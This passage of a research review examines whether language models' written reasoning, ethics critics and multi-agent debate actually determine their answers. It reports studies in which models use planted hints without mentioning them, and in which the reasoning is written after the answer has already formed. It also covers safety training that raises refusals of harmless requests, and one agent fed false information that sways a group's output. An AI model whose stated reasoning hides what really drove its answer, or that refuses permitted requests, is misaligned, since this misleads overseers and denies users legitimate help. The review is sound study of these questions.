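On the school maths, the model nearly always ignored the false step and reached the right answer, apparently because it could work out the sum from the question. The errors planted in that test were wrong numbers or operations, while the other two tests used false statements, so Jia and Mu also tried each kind of error on the other kind of task. The difficulty of the task mattered far more than the kind of error, since false statements misled the model in only 6.5 per cent of school maths cases and wrong numbers misled it in 64.5 per cent of harder arithmetic cases.

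The figure for hard reasoning may be too high. Two human annotators reclassified 40 per cent of a sample of wrong answers from that test as cases where the model had ignored the planted error. Jia and Mu say this does not change the direction of the trend. The measure can also miss real influence. A model that writes "wait, the problem says 3, not 7" and corrects the error has used the text, but it counts as unaffected because its answer is right.

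Jia and Mu did not test moral questions. If the pattern extends to them, a model could refuse a plainly dangerous request without using its reasoning, and the reasoning would matter mainly for borderline requests.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In a hint test, researchers ask a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model chooses B only when given the hint, the hint influenced its answer, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that suggesting an answer, or reordering the options, could change a model's choice without any matching change in its stated reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the finding to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. When a hint influenced these models' answers, the rate at which their reasoning mentioned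 it was often below 20 per cent. Jia and Mu cite this result as evidence against relying on written reasoning.

When a model uses a hint without mentioning it, its written reasoning leaves out a cause of the answer, but that reasoning may still have affected the answer. The hint may have led the model to write an argument for B, and the argument may then have led it to choose B. Similarly, a detail about the user might lead a model to write a paragraph about safety that never mentions the detail, and the model's refusal might still depend on that paragraph. *Lie to Me* (2026) also distinguishes faithfulness about planted hints from faithfulness in ordinary use, so the rate for one may not apply to the other.

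### Answers that form before the reasoning

Some answers can be predicted before the model writes any reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes on a model's activations at the last token before the reasoning began. On most tasks, the probes predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9. AUC (or AUROC) is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

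Cox and colleagues then pushed the activations along the direction that the probe had found. This often flipped the answer, usually much more often than pushes of equal size in unrelated directions did. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, similarly steered models' decisions about whether to use a software tool. The steering flipped between 7 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new decision.

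These experiments show that the model's internal state before it starts reasoning can cause the answer. The reasoning may still matter, because steering that early state also changes what the model writes, and the state might produce the answer through that text. To test this, a researcher would have to steer the early state while keeping the original reasoning, then leave the state unsteered and insert the reasoning written under steering.

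The role of written reasoning also depends on the question's difficulty. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that probes could read two large models' answers from their activations early in the reasoning on easy factual questions, but they saw genuine reasoning on difficult science questions. When the models backtracked in writing, the probes nearly always showed a large change in the answer the models were heading towards, so the backtracking wasn't just for show.

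Probes sometimes predict a model's decision poorly until the end of its reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined a model that can either act or abstain. Through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, probes predicted the decision with an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.68, no better than a prediction from the text alone. At the end, the AUROC was 0.976. That last score is weak evidence about what came earlier, because the activations may reflect a decision the model has just written down.

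### Checks that confirm and checks that correct

A reasoning model often reaches an answer and then checks it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often these checks changed the answer, using eight models and five sets of maths problems. More than 90 per cent of the checks confirmed the existing answer, and usually fewer than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. The checks used between 17 and 48 per cent of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 per cent.

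A check that confirms a right answer has done its job, so the rate of change alone says little. What matters is how the check treats right and wrong first answers:

$$A_{\text{final}} = A_{\text{first}} + (1 - A_{\text{first}})\,c - A_{\text{first}}\,d$$

$A_{\text{first}}$ and $A_{\text{final}}$ are the accuracy before and after the check, $c$ is the share of wrong answers it corrects, and $d$ is the share of right answers it makes wrong. If 80 per cent of first answers are right, and the check corrects a quarter of the wrong ones but makes one in 40 of the right ones wrong, it adds 5 points and removes 2, so final accuracy is 83 per cent. But Kang and colleagues found the same pattern on competition problems that the models often got wrong, where a good check would have had many errors to correct.

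They also trained two models on examples with different numbers of checks. Models trained on more checks scored 4.05 per cent higher on average, but 3.75 of that came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. So training a model on text that shows checking can improve its answers even if its own checks change those answers very little.

Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues (2025) tested an explicitly ethical check in *Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning*. They used a single prompt, whereas EthicMind runs its ethics stages as separate prompts. The prompt tells the model to draft a reply as a helpful assistant, then switch roles, evaluate the draft as a critic and write the final version. The ethical critic is given a list of tools such as duties, rights and utilitarian calculation, while a plain critic, used for comparison, is told only to reflect.

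A check can change many answers and still make them worse overall. On 1,100 questions about social stereotypes, the ethical critic corrected 40 of Llama 4 Maverick's answers and made 9 correct ones wrong. With Gemma 3 27B, it corrected 41 and made 50 wrong. Most of the answers it made wrong became "cannot be determined" even though the question contained enough information. A critic based on psychology did worse with Gemma on the same questions, correcting 59 answers and making 126 wrong, but on questions about common misconceptions it corrected 75 and made 25 wrong.

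The critics had a larger effect on harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of responses that gave the attacker what they wanted, as judged by GPT-5.

| Model | Draft, ethical critic | Final, ethical critic | Draft, plain critic | Final, plain critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73.1 | 9.1 | 31.7 | 25.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53.1 | 18.0 | 47.0 | 28.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46.5 | 27.7 | 51.2 | 36.6 |
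| Gemma 3 27B | 60.9 | 20.8 | 37.3 | 29.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 44.6 | 16.0 | 38.6 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.5 | 20.1 | 56.6 | 52.3 |

DeepSeek-V3's fall from 73.1 to 9.1 per cent harmful overstates the ethical critic's effect. Its drafts were much more harmful than those it wrote for the plain critic, perhaps because the model is told in the prompt that an ethical critic will follow and that it should hold nothing back at first. The drafts therefore don't show what the model would normally have said. It is safer to compare the final answers, of which 9.1 per cent were harmful with the ethical critic and 25.5 per cent with the plain one. The ethical critic did better in all six models. These figures exclude direct refusals made without a draft, but including them doesn't change that result.

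The ethical instructions clearly changed the answers, but the written evaluation may not have caused the change, because the model could also read the instructions while it wrote the final answer. To help find out, a researcher could run a forced-verdict test, replacing a critical evaluation with an approving one and checking whether the model then outputs its harmful draft.

### Reasoning about whether to refuse

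OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in 2024 to make a model's refusals depend on its reasoning about a written safety policy. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) describes two stages of training. The model first learns from examples how to recall the policy and reason about it. Then, in reinforcement learning, a second model judges its responses, taking safety into account, and supplies the reward. If this works as intended, the policy analysis affects the answer. But training changes the weights that produce both the analysis and the answer, so it could also make refusals more likely directly, without the analysis affecting them. A lower rate of harmful answers after training fits both explanations.

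Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether the reasoning affects refusals in four open models. One of them, GPT-OSS-20B, had received deliberative alignment. For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. They scored each answer's compliance from 0 to 1, then compared the spread of scores across all answers to a prompt with the spread among answers from the same chain. If there were only two chains, and every answer from one scored 0 and every answer from the other scored 1, the standard deviation would be 0.5 overall and zero within each chain.

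Fixing the chain reduced the spread in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a chain was 0.003, so the answer hardly varied once the reasoning was complete. This is good evidence that the reasoning influences the answer. Two runs on the same prompt start from identical activations, so if their chains consistently lead to different answers, the difference must have come from the text. However, GPT-OSS-20B refused many prompts every time, and the test can't show whether the reasoning mattered for those, or which part of the text mattered in any case. The answer might depend on a single line such as "this is disallowed", regardless of the analysis before it.

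Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, were more sceptical that the reasoning decides the answer. They also used GPT-OSS-20B, along with three other open models. A probe on the activations at the first token of the reasoning predicted whether the model would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. The first word itself was a much weaker predictor. The probe might be detecting how dangerous a request looks rather than a decision, but other tests also suggested that the model decides early.

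When Ri and colleagues turned the reasoning off, the majority verdict over 32 runs stayed the same for 70 to 97 per cent of prompts, so the decision-change rate $R$ was between 0.03 and 0.30. The reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more and the other three models comply more. Good moral reasoning should reduce both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests, but it did not do both in any of the four models.

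They also cut the reasoning short at various points and sampled eight answers from each. If $q$ is the share of refusals among answers from one point, their measure of how undecided the model still is comes to

$$V = 4q(1-q)$$

averaged over many chains. It is 1 when refusal and compliance are equally likely, 0 when the outcome is certain, and 0.19 when one outcome has a 95 per cent chance. The average was already below 0.2 after a fifth of the reasoning. Between 15 and 34 per cent of the chains contained a visible change of mind, such as a turn from "this seems fine" to "this could hurt someone". Of these changes, 71 to 92 per cent had no significant effect on the answer, and about three-quarters came when the outcome was already close to certain. The few that did have an effect nearly always moved the answer in the direction of the text.

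The two studies are compatible. For most requests, the prompt alone seems to determine whether the model refuses. For the rest, the reasoning can determine the answer, often within its first fifth. When it does so that early, the later weighing of reasons has little effect on the answer, though a reader might take it for the decision.

Ri and colleagues also measured models before and after several kinds of safety training. One method, STAR-1, trains a model on about 1,000 examples of reasoning based on a policy, much like the first stage of deliberative alignment. With Qwen3-8B, it reduced compliance with harmful requests from 86.9 to 41.0 per cent, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 6.0 to 45.5 per cent. That looks like a general shift towards refusal, as the rival explanation predicts. With GPT-OSS-20B, which already had deliberative alignment, STAR-1 instead raised compliance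 with harmful requests from 26.5 to 71.7 per cent and lowered refusals of harmless requests from 44.9 to 14.8 per cent.

A method called RAPO, which rewards safety analysis that fits the level of risk, cut harmful compliance in Olmo-3-7B-Think from 70.6 to 17.7 per cent but raised refusals of harmless requests from 21.2 to 49.9 per cent. The gap between the model's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 8 to 32 percentage points. That suggests it got better at telling them apart, although Ri and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly trade one kind of mistake for the other. The training methods they examined also did not consistently increase reversals in reasoning that affected the answer. The improvement could therefore have come directly from changes to the weights rather than from checking during reasoning, as with the maths models that gave better first answers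 after training on examples of checking.

Reasoning models can also detect harm without refusing. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in several poorly aligned reasoning models, a probe's refusal score stayed high through most of the reasoning and dropped sharply at the end. Removing a set of attention heads, which are sub-units of the attention step, raised the score at that point and cut the attack success rate to below 10 per cent in those models. Another part of the network had kept the detection of harm from producing a refusal.

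### Moral analysis and moral choices

Refusing a dangerous request is a narrow kind of moral decision. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six moral dilemmas. They had other models classify the reasoning using Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to applying universal principles. About 86 per cent fell in the top two stages.

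Overall, the Kohlberg stage of a model's reasoning was clearly associated with the action it chose (Cramér's V of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, argued from abstract principles and chose actions that Kasat and colleagues considered more typical of lower stages, a mismatch they call moral decoupling. This mismatch may partly reflect how the researchers matched actions to stages, because Kohlberg's stages describe how people justify a choice, and people at the same stage can choose differently. The association also doesn't show what caused the choices, because the same weights could produce the argument and the action separately.

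Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists*, compared how well models recognise misconduct with how well they decide what to do about it. Their test, IntegrityBench, has 36 research scenarios. Half involve misconduct, such as inventing data, and each of these is paired with a legitimate scenario that looks similar. The 18 model versions scored 56.8 out of 100 at naming the type of misconduct, or recognising that there was none, and 80.8 at choosing what to do with the research data they were given.

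Models that misclassified a scenario did slightly better on the decisions, scoring 85.7 compared with 79.4 for those that classified it correctly. This held in 17 of the 18 versions. Tripathi and colleagues conclude that a correct ethical action does not require a correct classification.

The gap between 56.8 and 80.8 is partly due to the format. The classification question has 19 possible answers and the decision questions have four, so guessing would score about 5 on the first and 25 on the second. Models that misclassified a scenario made better decisions mostly because of the mix of scenarios. Models classified the legitimate scenarios poorly (41.6) but decided well in them (89.1), so these scenarios make up about two-thirds of the wrong classifications and only a little over a third of the right ones. That difference alone would account for about 5 of the 6.3 points observed. Within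 each kind of scenario, then, a wrong classification seems to have made little difference to the decision.

Even so, the result is a correlation. Each question was a separate prompt, so the model could not see its own classification when it made the decision. IntegrityBench shows that models can often decide well without the right label, but a model that had to write down the label first might still follow it, even when the label was wrong. Turning on reasoning raised the overall score by only 1.3 points on average across nine pairs of models, and seven of the pairs showed no significant difference.

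In *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, Hiroki Fukui looked at whether models that repeat their ethical instructions also deliberate more. He ran over 600 simulations across four models, two languages and several forms of ethical instruction. In each simulation, ten agents talked for 16 turns under growing social pressure, and each could speak publicly, whisper to another agent or write a private monologue. Fukui measured repetition by how much the agents' wording overlapped with the instructions. He measured deliberation by counting phrases used to state conditions, consider other viewpoints or suggest alternatives, such as "from her perspective".

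The two measures were not significantly related (r = −0.161, p = 0.45). GPT-4o mini generally repeated the instructions most closely but averaged only 4 to 8 deliberative phrases per simulation, compared with about 44 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The correlation was calculated from only 24 combinations of model, instruction and language, so the true relationship could plausibly be anything from fairly strong and negative (about −0.53) to weak and positive (about 0.26).

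Fukui describes the phrase counts as unvalidated candidate measures. A model can write "from her perspective" out of habit, or weigh someone's interests without using any of the listed phrases. Longer outputs also contain more of these phrases. The simulations did not test whether the deliberation changed what the agents did. That test would require editing or deleting the agents' private monologues and running the same conversation again.

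## Does agreement among several modules or agents decide the answer?

The agents in Fukui's simulations talked but didn't have to decide anything together. Other systems require several parts to agree before answering, and their developers often present this consensus as a safeguard. "Consensus" can mean a weighted sum of experts' outputs inside one network, a vote over separate answers, or a discussion that continues until the agents agree.

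### Sums, votes and discussions

The weighted sum in a mixture of experts is not a vote on the reply, because each sum combines expert outputs for only one token in one layer. OLMoE has 16 layers, so it computes at least 4,800 of these sums for a 300-token reply. No expert evaluates the whole reply, so no expert's output is a judgment on whether to send it. Every selected expert also affects the sum, whereas the losing side in a majority vote has no effect on the result.

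In a real vote, each agent writes a complete answer without seeing the others' answers, and a rule reduces the answers to one. The agents can be different models or repeated runs of the same model. In a discussion, the agents read one another's answers and may revise their own. Many discussion systems end with a vote, so a good result could come from the vote alone.

The rule for combining the agents' votes or views determines how much control any one agent has. Suppose five agents, including an ethics agent, decide by majority vote whether to answer a request. The ethics agent's vote decides the result only when the other four split two against two, which happens in 35 per cent of cases if each of them independently votes to answer 60 per cent of the time. If the system answers only when all five vote to answer, the ethics agent can veto any reply. If the agents instead exchange messages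 until they agree, the other agents' messages may lead the ethics agent to drop its objection.

### The arithmetic of voting

If five independent voters are each right with probability $p$, the chance that at least three of them are right is

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

If five independent voters are each right with probability $p = 0.6$, their majority is right 68 per cent of the time. With $p = 0.4$, it is right only 32 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single voter. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that larger groups strengthen both effects. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time when $p = 0.6$ and about 2 per cent when $p = 0.4$.

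All of this depends on independence. If the voters tend to be right and wrong on the same questions, with a correlation of $\rho$ between any two of them, $N$ voters are worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, a formula that *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) applies to language models. With a correlation of 0.5, five voters are worth 1.7 and a hundred are worth just under 2. If all five make the same errors, $\rho$ is 1, they are worth one voter, and voting adds nothing.

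A vote among copies of one model, taken over many runs, picks the answer the model gives most often, so it can't help when that answer is wrong. Suppose two models each give the right answer 60 per cent of the time. The first has a 60 per cent chance of being right on every question, so a vote over enough runs would get nearly everything right. The second is always right on 60 per cent of the questions and always wrong on the rest, so more runs won't improve it. Real models fall in between. As the runs increase, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

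Voting over copies of a model can still help a lot. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites self-consistency, a 2023 method that raised accuracy on a set of school maths problems by 17.9 points. Wrong calculations tend to scatter over many numbers, so the right answer can win with less than half of the votes. A decision to answer or refuse has only two options, so wrong votes all go to the same one. If a model would comply with a given harmful request in 70 per cent of runs, a majority vote over five runs would result in compliance 84 per cent of the time.

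Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. This comparison slightly favours the single model, since someone has to know in advance which model is best. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but this is weak evidence for the study's conclusion that the group "knows" the answers, because 15 random guesses at a four-option question would include the right option 98.7 per cent of the time.

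*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement on wrong answers across much larger sets of models. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, so answers from a panel of the best models may be less independent than answers from a panel of mediocre ones.

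### Does discussion add anything to a vote?

To separate the effects of discussion and voting, *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared a vote on the agents' first answers, given before any discussion, with debates of two, three and five rounds. In some debates each agent received all the other agents' answers, in some it received only a few, and in others a central agent combined them. Each team consisted of five copies of one small model. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on seven sets of questions.

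| Procedure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Best form of debate | 73.8 | 69.9 |
| Worst form of debate | 65.5 | 56.7 |

With Qwen, the vote led only because of the arithmetic questions, where it scored 99 per cent and the best form of debate scored 76. On the other six sets, both averaged about 73 per cent. With Llama, the vote was still about two points ahead without the arithmetic questions. So the debates roughly matched the vote at best, even though they also ended in a vote and used much more computation.

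Choi and colleagues explain this with a model of how agents update their beliefs. An agent's belief is a list of counts, one for each possible answer. Suppose an agent starts with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, which gives it a 60 per cent chance of answering correctly. In each round it sees the latest answers of all five agents, including its own, and adds them to its counts. If $c$ of the five answers are right, its new chance of being right is

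$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{3+c}{5+5}$$

Every agent is right with probability 0.6, so $c$ is 3 on average, and $p_{\text{new}}$ is again 0.6 on average. An agent's probability of being right rises to 0.8 if it sees five right answers and falls to 0.3 if it sees none, but the gains and losses balance on average. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. Choi and colleagues prove that the result holds for any number of answers and rounds, provided that each agent is as likely to be right as the agents it listens to are on average.

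In this model, the agents' average accuracy stays level, but their answers become more alike, which lowers the effective number of voters. A vote after a debate therefore combines less independent information than a vote before it. The experiments fit this prediction. In five of the six combinations of model and debate format, five rounds of debate scored worse than two.

The theorem can't show that debate is useless, because it assumes that agents count answers and ignore arguments. People who favour debate expect right answers to come with better arguments and so persuade more agents. In experiments, however, the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round. Choi and colleagues also tested giving right answers an advantage, by fixing an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. Accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50.0 to 68.3 per cent, but the method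 needs an answer key.

One of the seven question sets is closer to ethics than the others. The agents had to pick which of two replies people had preferred, in data that companies use to train models to be helpful and harmless. Some debates beat the vote on these questions, by up to 4.3 points with Llama. But nearly all the scores were close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so neither debate nor voting seems to have been much use.

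Later experiments have mostly supported the main finding. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three tasks across 23 small models, but it had no advantage over a vote among nine independent runs, which used the same amount of compute. Nearly all the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange. *PACE* (2026) reviews a comparison by Tran and Kiela that gave debates and single agents the same number of reasoning tokens. Debate led by 7.7 points at 100 tokens, where both systems' reasoning was cut off, but a single agent led by 2.3 to 3.5 points at 1,000 tokens or more.

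Discussion appears to help in some cases. *MADA-RL* (2026) trained small models specifically to debate, and their accuracy fell by 5.2 points when they worked alone. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), agents judged whether other models' replies were unsafe, as an ethics component might. Their agreement with the correct labels rose from 0.57 without debate to 0.73 after three rounds, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Further rounds did not improve it. The debates cost about three times as much as a single judgement, so a vote that costs the same would be a fairer comparison than one judge working alone.

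### The rule that combines the answers

The same agents can give different final answers under different decision rules. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues tested seven rules on teams of three agents, all running the same Llama 3 model with different expert personas. Three were consensus rules, which ended the discussion when more than half, more than two-thirds or all of the agents agreed on a solution. The other four were voting rules, where the agents talked for three rounds and then voted.

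Consensus did better on three tests of knowledge, by 2.8 points on average, and voting did better on three tests of reasoning, by 13.2 points on average. Voting's lead on the reasoning tests varied widely, from 26.4 points on murder mysteries to 13.1 on reading comprehension and only 0.2 on general questions that take several steps to answer. The voting teams also talked for 3.4 rounds on average and the consensus teams for 1.4, so the rule was not the only difference between them. In a separate test, more rounds slightly lowered accuracy, but that test used the set of questions on which the choice of rule had hardly mattered.

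Under one voting rule, agents could approve as many answers as they liked, and 59 per cent of discussions ended without a decision because the agents approved nearly everything. An ethics panel that approves everything would be equally uninformative. On the reading test, the consensus rules were better than voting at recognising questions that the passage didn't answer, and the stricter rules were best, but they did worse on questions that the passage did answer. Requiring agreement seems to make a system withhold answers more often. A designer may want that from an ethics panel, but the system will probably withhold some good answers too.

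The rule for combining votes can change the answer even when the voters don't discuss the question. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, ran a small model 128 times on each of 12,032 exam questions and divided the runs for each question into 16 groups, each with one vote. They compared a majority vote with a rule under which a group whose runs disagreed passed part of its vote to groups with similar reasoning. On one philosophy question, the majority chose the wrong answer by ten votes to six, and the new rule chose the right one. Across all the questions, the new rule corrected 366 of the majority's errors but introduced 185 of its own, so accuracy rose only from 40.7 to 42.2 per cent.

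### When the majority is wrong

Agreement is a useful safeguard only if a group can abandon a wrong answer that most of its members hold. Wu, Li and Li (2025) studied this in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, using logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie and one may do either. The agents, usually three, first solved each puzzle alone. They then discussed the characters one at a time, and each agent could change its answer about a character after reading the arguments.

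Agents that started in a correct majority gave the right answer after discussion more than 97 per cent of the time. Those that started in a wrong majority corrected themselves in 34.4 per cent of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0 per cent with GPT-5 mini, and as few as 3.6 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. If 60 of 100 agents started in correct majorities and 40 in wrong ones, discussion at Flash-Lite's rate would correct one or two agents and mislead up to two others, leaving the number of right answers almost unchanged. At Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate, it would correct about 14.

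Even so, discussion improved the final answers. When Wu and colleagues combined the agents' initial answers by vote, teams solved 17.3 per cent of the four-character puzzles and 3.3 per cent of the eight-character ones. After the debate, they solved 69.3 and 36.0 per cent. A stronger model, GPT-5, broke ties, but that can't explain most of the improvement because the individual agents also improved, from 35.3 to 77.1 per cent on the four-character puzzles.

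This seems to contradict *Debate or Vote*, but the conditions were different. Agents can check an argument about a logic puzzle, which gives right answers an advantage that the martingale model leaves out. The teams also generally mixed stronger and weaker models, and the initial vote did worse than the average agent, as expected when most voters are usually wrong. Wu and colleagues conclude that a team's strongest member limits its performance. The initial vote is therefore a weak baseline, and a comparison with the strongest agent working alone for the same amount of time would be more informative.

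Mixed teams may also be better at overturning a wrong majority. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, they overturned 63.7 per cent of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9 per cent for teams of identical models. Who makes up the majority can matter as well. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models were more likely to adopt a wrong answer when the majority supposedly belonged to their own group, and less likely when it supposedly belonged to another. Group membership has no bearing on whether an answer is right, so agreement reached this way is not evidence for the answer.

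### Groups that deliberate on moral questions

Many moral questions have no agreed answer, so researchers usually can't measure how accurate a group is. They can still check whether groups reach different verdicts from individuals, and which members' views prevail.

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on moral dilemmas, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The groups had up to six rounds of discussion to try to reach a shared judgement. Each agent rated how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good, from 1 to 7. In dilemmas about harming someone directly, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, groups rated the harm as more acceptable than individuals did. The odds of a higher rating were an estimated 1.8 times as high in groups (a log-odds effect of 0.594).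 All six models showed the shift, although GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly in dilemmas about indirect harm, such as flipping a switch.

Here the average moved in one direction, even though the group members were identical. This differs from the martingale pattern, in which discussion moves individual agents but leaves the average unchanged. A vote over separate copies would have reproduced the model's usual judgement, so the discussion or the instructions that came with it must have changed the verdicts. The groups also wrote much more than the single agents before giving a rating. Testing a single copy that reconsiders the dilemma six times would help show whether the shift requires other agents.

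The reason for the shift is less clear. Human groups also become more willing to sacrifice one person for many, apparently because they pay more attention to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that the models either give less weight to moral rules or become more impartial between people. Their figures support the first explanation better. Willingness to use harm as a means rose significantly in five of the six models. They report an overall rise in impartial concern, but by their own estimates for individual models, it fell in five of the six.

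When the agents are different models, one of them may determine most of the verdicts. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had pairs of models debate who was at fault in everyday dilemmas. When a GPT model debated a Gemini model, the GPT model changed its first verdict in only six debates (0.6 per cent), while the Gemini model changed its verdict in 41.2 per cent. When they agreed after first disagreeing, it was nearly always because the Gemini model had changed its verdict, so removing that model would have changed very few of the agreed verdicts. When Gemini debated Claude, each changed its verdict in about a third of the cases.

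Agents can also agree because they have lost track of the facts. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 1,044 questions based on news stories and 710 moral disputes from Reddit on which human judges had disagreed. They divided the facts of each case among several agents, told each agent which side to start on, and let them talk for three rounds. The agents' positions converged, but between 22 and 72 per cent of the most important facts disappeared from the discussion. In a control on the news questions, GPT-4.1 agents that talked lost 68 per cent of those facts, while agents that went through three rounds without reading one another's messages lost 19 per cent.

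The groups' final majorities matched the same model's direct answer in 66 to 76 per cent of the moral cases. Two unrelated yes-or-no verdicts would match about half the time if both answers were equally common. The model's initial leaning therefore seems to influence the consensus considerably, despite the sides Wan and colleagues assigned, but it doesn't determine the outcome.

Wan and colleagues also gave groups of agents clear-cut moral cases that a single model had judged correctly, and the groups got 19.2 per cent wrong. That figure can't show whether discussion does more harm than good, because the groups could not do better than the single model on these cases. Each agent also started with only some of the facts.

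In another experiment with the news questions, the researchers gave one agent false information and told it to argue the opposite side from the other agents. This resembles a forced-verdict test on one member of a group. The false information appeared in 58.9 per cent of the groups' final outputs, although the underlying model, GPT-4.1, had identified all of it as false when given the complete article. Adding agents to make a system safer may therefore also give an attacker more places to intervene.

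### Commercial multi-agent systems

Some companies sell a group of agents as a single product. LatestLY's *Grok 4.20 Launched With Multi-Agent Architecture for Deeper Reasoning* (2026) reports that when xAI launched the model in March 2026, it claimed that "four independent agents" analyse a question and "debate each other". Oracle's customer guide, *xAI Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent*, describes something closer to a division of labour, in which different agents search the web, analyse data and combine the findings. Agents with different tasks can't outvote one another because they aren't answering the same question.

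According to xAI's *Model Capabilities*, users receive only the final response of a "leader agent" and a record of the tools it used. The other agents' reasoning and outputs are encrypted. In a similar system from OpenAI, a root agent assigns parts of a task to subagents and combines their work into one answer. In both systems, the other agents seem to act as advisers. If one of them raised a moral objection, the lead agent could presumably leave it out of the answer, and the user might never know.

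No independent group seems to have published an ablation of either system. Verdent, a software vendor, quotes two measurements of how often Grok 4.20 avoids making things up, 83 per cent from xAI and 78 per cent from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Both measure the whole system, so they don't show what the debate contributes. Customers can compare Grok 4.20 running with 4 agents and with 16, using a setting listed in the documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents. But 16 agents use more computation than 4, so a better score with 16 wouldn't show that the agents had learned anything from one another.

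## How much do a designer's intention and a model's own account count as evidence?

Customers of a system like Grok 4.20 usually can't remove one of its agents and rerun the same request, but they can read the developer's description and ask the model how it works. The value of either account as evidence depends on how often they would get the same account if it were false.

### Parts named after abilities

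The AI researcher Drew McDermott complained in 1976 that his colleagues named the parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped the parts would have. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his main example, a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". By using that name, the researcher assumes what he has to show, and McDermott thought it could mislead the researcher most of all. He advised renaming the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince people that G0034 implemented some part of understanding.

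*Truly Part of You*, on the Read the Sequences site, gives another of his examples. A program records that happiness is a state of mind by linking the label HAPPINESS to the label STATE-OF-MIND. If a programmer renames the second label G1073, the program runs exactly as before, but now it seems to record only that happiness is a G1073, because readers had supplied the rest of the meaning from the English words.

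The same exercise works on ethics components. Suppose Jahn and colleagues had called GRACE's "Moral Module" G0034. They could still say that G0034 gives another module a list of permitted actions, but that connection wouldn't show that the list had anything to do with morality. To find out, someone would have to look at which actions it permitted.

When a stage is built from a prompt, its name can affect the output because the name is part of the model's input. A model told to act as "an ethicist" may produce different text from one told to act as "G0034". Renaming such a stage is therefore a small experiment, although any change in the output might be only a change in vocabulary.

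McDermott also mocked the belief that modules would solve their builders' problems if they could talk to one another in natural language. Ireson-Paine (2009) suspected that far fewer people still made this mistake, in a summary that shares its title, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, with McDermott's paper. Language models have since made such conversations easy to build, but the experiments on debate show that these conversations often improve little on a vote.

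### What a part is for and what it does

A name like "UNDERSTAND" blurs a distinction that philosophers draw between two notions of function. Larry Wright argued for one of them in the 1970s: a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there, as pumping blood explains why hearts exist. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) defends a historical version of this idea. A heart's "proper function" is what earlier hearts did that led to more hearts. A tool can get its proper function from its maker's purpose, so a can opener that doesn't work still has the function of opening cans.

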